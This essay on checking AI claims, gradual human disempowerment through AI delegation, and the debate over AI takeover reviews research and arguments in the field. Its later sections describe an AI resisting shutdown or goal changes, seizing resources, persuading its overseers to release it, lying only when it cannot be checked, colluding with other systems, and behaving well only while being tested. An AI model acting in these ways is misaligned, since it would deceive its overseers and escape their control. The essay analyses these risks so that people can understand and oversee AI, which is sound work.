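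These rules let AI help with correctness and test authors mainly on understanding and importance. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk alone. But reviewers don't have to watch the video. They also can't interrupt it with questions, so an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote.

Others would have chosen different rules. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) proposes dividing submissions into tracks, and notes that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at the major conferences, is becoming more frequent. In the TYPES mailing list discussion *AI-generated conference submissions*, one contributor saw no need even to disclose the use of AI, and thought AI-assisted papers might deserve more trust because AI helps authors produce machine-checked proofs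 in a reasonable time. That is a good argument about correctness, but it doesn't help an audience understand a result that the speaker can't explain.

### When people have to wait for the answer

Most fields have nothing like Lean. Nobody can prove from first principles that a drug works, so researchers have to test it on patients.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as choosing which idea to test next. A researcher picks the best idea with probability β (beta) and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the ideas would work, then:

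chance that the next test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × *r*

Suppose one candidate drug in ten would work and each test takes three months. A researcher with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19% of tests, so finding a working drug takes about 16 months on average. An AI with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of tests and takes about 3.3 months. Even an AI that always picked correctly would need three months. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one, mainly because each physical test took 100 times as long.

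The model leaves out the possibility that greater intelligence could shorten a test. For example, a good researcher might find a blood marker that predicts within a week whether a drug will work, but would first have to show that the marker is reliable, which also takes time. Slow tests do have an advantage for people, because the AI has to wait for the results too, and anyone can count how many patients recovered, even if nobody understands how the drug works.

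### What a proof couldn't settle about encryption

In late November, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new US standards for encryption and digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the underlying mathematical problems. Confirming the theorem behind the attack was easier than judging its consequences. Three independent researchers confirmed the theoretical attack for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

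Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with several members of an expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel explained that the attack is important "asymptotically", which means that it gains an advantage as the problems get very large. A simplified example with invented formulas shows why that may not matter in practice:

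| Size of the problem, *n* | Old attack: 2^*n* steps | New attack: *n*^(5 × log₂ *n*) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^320 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^405 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^500 |

In this example, the new attack is far better at size 1,024 but worse at size 256. The two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep the relevant size at 256 and become more secure by adding components of that size. The panel found that the real attack needs vastly more computation against these standards than the best earlier attacks, which already need far too much to be practical.

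The panel expected someone to improve the attack soon but didn't know whether that would make the standards easier to break. It advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort, and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. It also recommended developing alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. A proof checker can't determine how much efficiency to give up for protection against an attack that may never come.

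The panel also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent. Anthropic had found no better attack on another type of lattice, and the panel counted this as evidence that systems built on it are safe, though the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits told organizations already using the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to lose data through a rushed mistake than through the attack. Ryan expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results meant. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, but that cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate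 their projections.

Outsiders had even less evidence to examine that week when US officials urged a faster move away from older encryption. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government but did not publish the details, so secrecy rather than difficulty prevented other people from checking the findings. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had to infer from the wording of the official advice that one common type of encryption, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

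### Claims with no quick test

Suppose an AI recommends spending $20 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 200 years. Economists often reduce the value of future money by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, preventing the damage is worth about $137 billion today, far more than the plan costs, but at 3% it is worth less than $3 billion. An AI could attach a machine-checked proof to a recommendation for or against the plan. The proof would confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not which percentage to use or whether the damage would really occur.

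People could wait 200 years to see what happens, but they would still see only the result of the choice they made and could not compare it with the result of the other choice. All forecasts of the far future have this problem, and many claims about economic policy have a milder version of it.

Claims about safety can be just as hard to check. If an AI reports that its successor is safe to release, people can test the successor, but only in situations they can set up. They can also ask experts whether the safety research behind the report is good, but the *TASTE* experiment found that experienced researchers often disagree about the quality of such research.

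### Depending on AI for evidence

People usually notice that a source is wrong by comparing it with something else. A driver finds out that a navigation app is out of date when the road ends at a river. For a claim about the economy, people are more likely to check official statistics, published studies or a colleague's opinion. If AI systems collect the statistics, carry out the studies and advise the colleague, the same mistake may appear in all of them. People who no longer do this work will also lose the skill to redo it, and could then be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

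This argument applies even if AI is honest and rarely wrong. A very accurate AI makes the problem worse, because people have less reason to pay for other sources of evidence.

People have already used AI to check AI in one small case. The cryptography panel used AI models to help estimate how many operations the attack that Claude had found would take. The panel's estimate was far above 2^1,000, a number with 302 digits, so the attack would be infeasible even if the AI had overestimated by a factor of 10^100. If the estimate had been close to what computers can do, the panel would have had to rely much more on the AI's arithmetic.

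People already rely on experts they can't check directly, but some of the safeguards they have could fail with a superintelligence. Few heart patients could say whether their cardiologist is right, but they can see over time whether treatments work, rival doctors can point out mistakes, and anyone who distrusts the whole profession can in principle train to join it. No one could train to match a superintelligence. A second opinion from a copy of the same model wouldn't catch a mistaken belief that both copies held. And if all the available systems shared an aim that conflicted with the patients' interests, none would have a reason to expose the others.

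Another reply is that people can use several separate systems and trust an answer only when they all agree, but this helps much less if the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together on only one question in 8,000. But suppose 1% of questions fool all three, perhaps because the systems learned from the same flawed studies, and the rest of their mistakes are unrelated. They will then all be wrong together on about one question in 100, and people will be more confident in the wrong answer because the systems agree.

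The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP came from rival companies and differ at some key steps, so they have the kind of independence this reply depends on. But AI systems from different companies learn from much the same books and papers, so they could make the same mistakes. If they shared an aim, they could also deliberately agree on a false answer. Debate between AIs has the same weakness, since it works only if each side actually tries to expose the other's false claims.

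People can also track how often an AI is right. If it answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, a statistician can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about 0.3% of such questions wrong. This is strong evidence about similar questions but not about different ones, and people can't build such a record for forecasts that take 200 years to check. A new version of the AI may also behave differently from the version that was tested.

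Encryption shows how a good record can mislead. Anthropic and OpenAI say in a joint statement that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. But they also say that the newly found weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The affected systems had withstood human attackers, but that record did not predict how they would do against AI.

An AI that wanted to mislead people could answer correctly whenever they were able to check and lie only when they weren't, so its record would be perfect. People can make this harder by mixing in questions whose answers they have kept secret or will learn later, so that the AI can't tell when it is safe to lie. This takes time and money, which a company with impatient competitors may not want to spend. It also requires some questions whose answers people can find without the AI's help.

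## Would people keep control of an economy run by AI?

Checking an AI's work takes time and money, so a company that skips the checks can often undercut one that doesn't. If enough companies skip them, people could lose control of the economy without any AI lying to them or trying to seize power.

Imagine a supermarket chain that uses AI to choose suppliers, set prices and schedule deliveries. The managers can overrule any decision, but the chain loses money whenever they stop to review one, so after a few years they rarely review any. The AI does what the owners asked for, but in practice nobody at the company decides what the shops sell.

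### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to a whole society. They observe that economies and governments serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People influence them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because companies and governments need them and so can't neglect them too badly.

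A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. In the US, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need workers to tax, officials to carry out policy and soldiers to fight. Even a dictator depends on police officers who could refuse an order. In the past, needing people gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

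AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI did nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, people would have little other work to move to. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose little by neglecting its schools, and one with automated police wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

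Competition then pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI. Suppose two groups of companies start with the same output. One group keeps people in charge of every major decision and grows 5% a year, while the other delegates those decisions to AI and grows 15%. After 20 years, the second group produces 86% of their combined output, even if no manager in either group has changed their mind about delegating. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to face similar pressure, because a government that insists on human officials and generals could fall behind its rivals.

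People may also stop preparing for some jobs before AI is ready to do them. Students who expect AI to take over translation have little reason to spend years learning Japanese. There will then be fewer good translators, and more reason to use AI.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps by owning shares or receiving government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy looks prosperous.

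The argument requires only AI that is better and cheaper than people at most jobs, not a superintelligence. It also applies even if no AI is misaligned, so Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the problem. Their claim is about what is likely in practice, not what is possible in principle, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

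The argument is hard to test because no society has ever run without people's work, so nobody knows how much that work protects them. The closest comparison is with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can more easily ignore their citizens. Norway is a democracy with a lot of oil revenue, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work.

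*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a decade, or an early disaster frightened governments, people would have more time to notice what they were losing and respond.

### Cheap work and expensive checking

One might expect companies to check AI's work carefully for their own protection. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why they often wouldn't. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of having AI do the task falls as computing power and data grow. The cost of having a person check the result falls much more slowly, if at all:

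cost of checking = checker's pay × time until mistakes show / checker's experience

A programmer finds out almost immediately whether a program will run, but it can take years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. Experts can often predict the outcome from experience, but they are expensive. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

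The two costs divide tasks into four zones (the examples are illustrative):

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap for AI to do** | Safe industrial zone: sorting a database | Runaway risk zone: planning a pension fund's investments |
| **Expensive for AI to do** | Artisan zone: restoring an antique clock | Pure tacit zone: leading a country through a new kind of crisis |

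In the runaway risk zone, using AI without checking it can be the best choice for a company even if it is bad for everyone else. Suppose an insurer uses AI to decide claims, 1% of the decisions are wrong, and each check costs $30. A wrong decision costs the insurer $1,000 in complaints and lost customers, and costs other people $9,000. By skipping a check, the insurer saves $30 and loses an average of $10, so it skips the check. But the average loss to society is $100, including the insurer's $10, so society would be better off if the insurer checked. If the law made the insurer pay for all the damage, checking would be cheaper for it than not checking, which is why Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules.

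### The alignment maintenance frontier

Suppose the insurer's AI decides 1,000 claims a week and the staff have time to check 500 of them. If the AI's output grows to 10,000 claims a week but the staff's checking hours stay the same, the share they check falls from 50% to 5%. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the staff catch every mistake in the claims they check, the number of mistakes that get through rises from 5 a week to 95. To keep it at 5, the insurer would need an AI that made mistakes about one-nineteenth as often.

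Catalini and colleagues expect alignment to get worse instead, because they think it needs constant maintenance. In their model, human steering and checking improve alignment, while the gap between what AI can do and what people can check erodes it. The alignment maintenance frontier is the level at which these two effects balance:

alignment = *h* / (*h* + *d* × *g*)

Here *h* is the share of people's time spent steering and checking, and *d* is how quickly alignment drifts when nobody corrects it. The gap, *g*, is the share of tasks that AI can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably check. Alignment runs from 0 to 1, and it improves when it is below the frontier and decays when it is above.

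The insurer's AI can handle every claim, so *g* is simply the unchecked share, which rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Suppose that the staff spend half their time on steering and checking, that *d* is 0.01, and that alignment means the share of claims the AI decides correctly:

- before: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 99.0%
- after: 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 98.1%

The error rate nearly doubles, so about 177 mistakes a week get through instead of 95 once alignment settles at its new level. To return alignment to 99%, the staff would have to spend about 91% of their time on steering and checking, even allowing for the extra claims they would check. About 90 mistakes a week would still get through, because most claims would remain unchecked.

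The formula shows how fixed checking hours could become a problem, but it isn't evidence that they will. Catalini and colleagues assume that alignment drifts in proportion to the gap, and they don't measure how fast. Less checking doesn't by itself make a program worse, but a program may get worse if its developers keep training it on unchecked results or if it starts to receive new kinds of claims.

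The share of claims checked is also a crude measure of control. A random sample of 500 claims estimates the error rate almost as well for 10,000 claims as for 1,000. If the rate jumped from 1% to 5%, the staff would find about 25 mistakes in their weekly sample instead of 5, and could stop the AI. They could also choose which claims to check. If the 500 they chose contained 80 of the week's 100 mistakes, only 20 would get through.

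Sampling is much less useful for catching rare but disastrous mistakes. If one claim in 10,000 contained a ruinous mistake, a random sample of 500 would include it only about one week in 20. Both methods also depend on staff who can recognize a mistake.

### Where would the checkers come from?

People usually learn to recognize mistakes by doing routine work. A junior accountant who has prepared hundreds of tax returns can tell when one looks odd. If AI prepares the returns, fewer people will get that experience, a problem that Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, a society's experience eventually settles at this level:

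experience = (routine work + deliberate practice) / rate at which experience fades

If routine work falls by 80% and nobody practices in any other way, experience eventually falls by 80% too. Each check then costs five times as much, because its cost is inversely proportional to experience. Catalini and colleagues cite an early example from a study of robotic surgery, in which trainees had to learn essential skills unofficially.

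Today's experts also help AI replace them. When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft, the correction can become training data for the next version. Lawyers as a group might do better to refuse this work, but any lawyer who refuses loses the fee to one who accepts.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could practice on simulated cases, much as pilots use flight simulators, and that AI could make these simulations cheap and realistic. But they acknowledge that if a simulation captured everything about a task, an AI could learn the task from it too. Such practice could therefore make people competent checkers but not keep them ahead of AI.

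Companies will be tempted to save money by using AI to check the work of other AI. In the model, this increases the share of work that appears to have been checked, but alignment drifts faster because the two systems tend to miss the same mistakes. This result may be too pessimistic, since AI critics helped weaker judges in several of the debate experiments.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

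Some economists reply that people will always have useful work to do, even if AI is better at everything, because people will have a comparative advantage in some tasks. This means that people would give up less of other output by doing those tasks than AI would.

Suppose a person and an AI system can each spend the day drafting contracts or designing gardens:

| | Contracts per day | Gardens per day | Contracts given up per garden |
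|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| AI | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the person gives up fewer contracts to design a garden. If they trade 0.4 contracts for each garden, the person can design four gardens and exchange them for 1.6 contracts, instead of drafting one contract. The AI's owner also gains, because the owner gives up 0.4 contracts for each garden instead of 0.5. Both sides can gain from trade however far ahead the AI is, as long as the figures in the last column differ and the AI's time is limited.

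But comparative advantage guarantees only that the person can do better by trading than by not trading. They may still earn less than they did before AI, and less than they need to live on. The AI's owner will never pay more than 0.5 contracts for a garden, so the person can't earn more than two contracts a day. If AI lowers the price of a contract to $1, they earn at most $2 a day. Food and housing require land and energy, which may become more expensive if AI companies want them too.

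Economic models differ on what would happen to wages. Catalini and colleagues describe a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo in which AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. People's wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Total wages end up at least as high as before, but labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

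Even good wages would not guarantee workers political power. Suppose wages stay at $10 trillion while GDP grows from $17 trillion to $1,000 trillion. Workers would be no poorer, but their share of GDP would fall from 59% to 1%, and a general strike might hardly interrupt production.

People could interrupt production by refusing to work if the remaining 1% were work that AI couldn't do and everything else depended on. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of what passengers spend on flights, but they can ground every plane. So people's bargaining power depends less on their share of income than on whether anyone can replace them. Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed". Catalini and colleagues disagree, because they think an economy full of AI would still depend on people to decide what they want and to check the results.

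### Could owners and voters set the rules?

People would still own companies and elect governments. A law requiring human approval for major decisions would apply to every company in the country, so careful companies would no longer lose business to careless ones at home. They could still lose it to foreign competitors unless other countries passed similar laws. Managers would also have to review the decisions properly, because a manager who signs 300 a day has no more control than the managers of the supermarket chain.

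Governments could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would prevent poverty but make people more dependent on the state. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and cooperative, whereas one that pays their living costs has power over them. AI companies could meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

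But people who don't work can still have political influence. Pensioners in many democracies have a great deal because they vote. Their countries still depend on other people's work, so their influence doesn't show that voting would be enough to keep people in control if hardly anyone worked. It does suggest that whether people keep control depends partly on how strong a country's democratic institutions are before AI takes over most jobs.

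### Would checking become an industry?

If unchecked AI work is risky, customers should be willing to pay more for work that someone has checked. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell AI's work with a guarantee to compensate customers if it fails. They also expect a market for tamper-proof records of how the work was produced and who approved it. These markets could create well-paid jobs and give companies a reason to invest in better ways of checking.

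However, a market like this would probably provide too little checking. The insurer's customers might pay for checks that protect them, but neither they nor the insurer would pay to protect strangers. Buyers must also be able to tell good checks from bad ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors relied on rating agencies to assess complicated mortgage investments. The sellers of those investments paid the agencies, which gave their top rating to many that later failed.

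Catalini and colleagues therefore look to governments as well as the market. They think people could keep up with AI if governments made companies liable for the harm they cause and treated the means of checking AI's work as a public good, like roads. This view is more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues', but it depends on governments acting while voters can still influence them.

### How much have people delegated so far?

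AI companies have good reason to delegate work to AI early, since they understand the technology and have the newest models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks
 that researchers gave them in October without needing help, up from 23% in March, where the hours are how long a person would take. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development.

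The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not of all the company's research. Researchers probably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail. Some of the increase since March could come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate.

Google DeepMind's report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that about 88% of code changes at the company still needed a person to steer or contribute. But AI completed 91.3% of code changes, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). Only 11.9% counted as fully autonomous, which meant that a person had given fewer than three rounds of instructions.

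AI writes most of the code at Google DeepMind, and people still direct most of the work. But the number of instructions people give doesn't show how well they understand the code. An engineer could give an AI five instructions and still approve its code without reading it.

Google DeepMind may also have growing reason to delegate more work to AI. In October, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. If AI is speeding up the work, each hour spent waiting for human approval holds up more of it.

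Evidence about the wider economy is mixed. Much of it concerns young workers, who are the most likely to do the routine work that AI can take over. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that in the US jobs most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. A Statistics Canada study in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

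The US and French findings are what one would expect at the start of a missing junior loop. An earlier US study, which Catalini and colleagues cite, found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate work rather than to help them do it. But higher interest rates or a weak economy could also reduce hiring of young people, and the Canadian finding is a reason to take such explanations seriously.

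These employment figures don't measure control. A company could hire no juniors for five years while its senior staff still made every important decision. Another could keep all its employees and have them approve whatever AI recommended.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Companies could also record how often managers reject an AI's recommendations. If rejections fell almost to zero, the recommendations might have become very good, or managers might have stopped reading them. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and checking whether anyone objected.

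## Does greater intelligence bring the power to escape control?

A company that has handed its decisions to AI could still take them back if it was willing to lose money. Regaining control would be much harder if the AI worked against people and planned far better than they did. Some researchers expect such an AI to overcome any restraint, much as a good chess program beats any human player.

### The case for takeover

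The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has studied this problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* illustrates the danger with the chess program Stockfish, which takes its opponents' pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates them. It changes its plans when an opponent blocks them, and nothing the opponent does will make it go easy on them. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue its goal in the physical world in the same way.

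Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, use the same comparison and don't expect the contest to be close. As one *Book Review* explains, the title refers to a superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques in roughly today's conditions, not to every possible superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon, but they expect that safe ways of building AI exist in principle.

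The argument needs three premises: the AI's goals conflict with people's, it has a large strategic lead, and it has the means to act in the world.

An AI's goals can conflict with people's without any malice. A system that completes long, difficult projects has to keep going when something gets in its way. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the path is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. So is anyone who wants to switch the system off or change its goal, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. Money, energy and influence help with almost any goal, so the system would have reason to acquire those too. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. MIRI also doubts that developers can reliably choose an AI's goals, because training rewards only behavior and can teach an AI not to harm people without making it care about them.

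A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. MIRI imagines superintelligent AI as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, getting through almost 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI expects such an AI to win a conflict because it would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

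The third premise is about access. MIRI accepts that an AI buried deep underground with no network connection could do no harm, but it would also be useless, and developers want their systems to affect the world. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a new superintelligence would probably need people's permission to operate at first. It might get that permission by persuasion. In 2002, Yudkowsky ran online chats in which a person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours to talk a gatekeeper into letting it out. At least two gatekeepers let it out, even though the "AI" had nothing to offer them. But they knew that no real AI would escape, so the result is weak evidence of how a guard would behave with lives at stake.

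The chess comparison leaves out resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, and a strong amateur could beat Stockfish if it started without its queen and both rooks. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources, including the factories, power stations and armies. MIRI would answer that the AI could wait until it is ready. It could first make itself indispensable, and people might give it control of many of those resources. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book leaves open whether a takeover would succeed, how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

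### Would a powerful AI leave people powerless?

An AI could become very powerful without people losing power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and so able to do more, but their patients gain as well. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about the power to do things, because that power helps with almost any goal. The argument needs further premises to show that people would end up with less power.

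Bales supplies the missing premises for three different outcomes:

- **Domination:** AI controls what people do, with no regard for their interests.
- **Incapacitation:** People lose the food, homes or freedom they need to build good lives.
- **Disenfranchisement:** Humanity loses its influence over the course of civilization.

Losing control of the future and being harmed can happen separately. For example, if AI systems left Earth to humanity and built a civilization across the rest of the galaxy, people might live well but have almost no say in what civilization became.

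An AI might dominate people to use their labor or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this would happen only if its abilities fell in a "Goldilocks zone". A weak system couldn't control people, while a very strong one would have no use for their work and nothing to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through this zone, but any system able to dominate people might already be too strong to need to.

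A system above the zone could still destroy people by taking the resources they need to live, just as builders destroy the weeds on a construction site. How likely this is depends on how broad the system's goals are. A program that has one minute to give advice on a share trade needs few resources, while one that tries to make as much money as possible, forever, can always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have such broad goals, and guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

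Bales also questions whether an AI would use force. He points out that countries often trade with neighbors they could invade, because war is expensive and the victims fight back. MIRI replies that comparative advantage makes trade better than no trade, but not better than taking everything. As an example, it notes that when cars replaced working horses, people stopped keeping most of the horses and turned the surplus into glue.

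Whether an AI would trade with people or use force against them depends on how much more it could gain by force. Suppose it would get 10 units of whatever it values by trading, 100 by seizing everything, and nothing if the attempt failed. Force would be the better choice if its chance of success was above 10%. If seizing everything was worth only 11 units, the chance would have to be above 91%. So an AI with modest goals might keep trading even when it would probably win a war, while one with unlimited goals might attack even when it would probably lose.

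Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and have broad goals, but that the arguments for those assumptions are still speculative.

### What do past conquests show?

History includes many cases in which a small force took control of a much larger society. Warnings about superintelligence often cite them, along with invasive species that overran new territory:

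| Case | What helped the winners |
|---|---|
| Cortés in the Aztec Empire, 1519–1521 | Steel, horses and guns; tens of thousands of local allies; smallpox |
| Pizarro in the Inca Empire, from 1532 | Steel and horses; a civil war among the Incas; disease |
| Portugal in the Indian Ocean, 16th century | Ships with cannon; skill at ocean navigation |
| The Bolsheviks in Petrograd, 1917 | Discipline; early control of bridges, stations and telephone exchanges |
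| Rabbits in Australia, from the 19th century | Fast breeding; few predators |

The Spaniards had the same kind of brain as the Aztecs, and rabbits are no cleverer than the animals they displaced, so these cases can't show that intelligence brings power. They do show that a small group can defeat a large one if it has the right advantages, and a superintelligence might be able to create some of those advantages. It could design better weapons or offer one country help against another, as Cortés did with the Aztecs' enemies.

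A list of famous conquests also omits the failures. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and equipment much like that of Cortés, and only four of them survived.

Human dominance over other animals is a better precedent, because intelligence was the main difference. But people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before they had much power over the planet. Luuk explains this delay with the example of Archimedes, who was one of the most brilliant people in history but couldn't have discovered relativity, because it depends on mathematics and measurements that didn't exist for another 2,000 years.

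A superintelligence would start in a much better position than Archimedes, since it could learn from nearly everything people have written. How quickly it could become powerful depends on how much it could do with existing knowledge and how much it would still have to find out.

### Why speed matters

People can respond to a new danger only as fast as they can think, talk and pass laws. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 take place in ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the leaders would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

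The paper argues that AI could really cause this kind of acceleration. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the total thinking that AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Suppose human effort grows by 4% a year and AI effort grows 25-fold, starting from a thousandth of the human level:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
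| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1,040 | 25 | 6% |
| 2 | 1,082 | 625 | 60% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 15,625 | 881% |

In this example, AI makes little difference in the first year and does over 90% of the work by the third. The example assumes that AI effort can replace human effort, and that neither has to wait for experiments.

Progress would be faster still if AI improved AI, as in the intelligence explosion that Good described. In exponential growth the doubling time stays the same, while in hyperbolic growth it keeps getting shorter. If a system's ability doubled in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, it would in theory become infinite after 24 months. Genewein and colleagues note that real processes usually run into obstacles and level off long before that point, but nobody knows when this would happen with AI.

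People could lose control of AI without an infinite intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made AI progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think losing control would be the most likely result of running such a process at full speed, because nobody could safely test its later stages in advance.

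MIRI's critics agree that the speed of AI progress matters but think MIRI overestimates it. *The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One critic replied on an online forum that this seemed false, at least so far, for chess, mathematics, programming and several other tasks. If roughly human-level systems existed for three years before far superhuman ones, people could use the earlier systems for safety research and defense. The critic estimated that this three-year gap would make a takeover about a third as likely.

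A defender answered with an analogy. A city can learn a lot from raising a baby dragon, but once the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, those lessons have to work the first time, whether the dragon took a day or ten years to grow. If 24 important things change as the dragon grows up, and the city sees early signs of 12 and predicts another 6, the remaining 6 will still be surprises.

The critic pointed out that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of conditions doesn't always matter. The change matters most if the system behaves well only because it isn't yet strong enough to win a conflict with people. An AI might be able to tell that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, which a car in a crash test can't do. Slower progress gives people time for more tests, but they would also need a way to tell whether a system that behaves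 well is only waiting until it is stronger.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry more about AI's power, meaning its ability to change the world, than about its intelligence. Modern people can alter the climate, which Stone Age people couldn't, because they have better tools and more knowledge, not better brains. On this view, people can control a very intelligent system by limiting what it can do. A hospital could let AI recommend a dose but not operate the infusion pump, and a stock exchange could halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Genewein and colleagues summarize the view as a prediction that AI's effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

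Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to try AI in minor roles before they trust it with important ones. MIRI objects that a minor role can't show how a system would behave with real power, any more than a board game can show whether a politician would abuse high office. Competitors may also push one another to remove the limits on AI's role, as in the economy.

Luuk makes a similar case with a formula. Intelligence (*I*), knowledge (*K*) and control (*C*) are each a number from 0 to 1, where control means the actions a system is able and allowed to take:

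impact = *I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*

A perfectly intelligent and knowledgeable system with little control (*C* = 0.1) scores 0.3, while a mediocre one with a lot of control (*I* = 0.2, *K* = 0.5, *C* = 0.9) scores 1.44. A system with no control scores zero, however intelligent it is. But the formula only expresses Luuk's view that control matters most and isn't evidence for that view. The main dispute is whether a very intelligent system could increase its own control by hacking computers or persuading people, and the formula doesn't settle that either.

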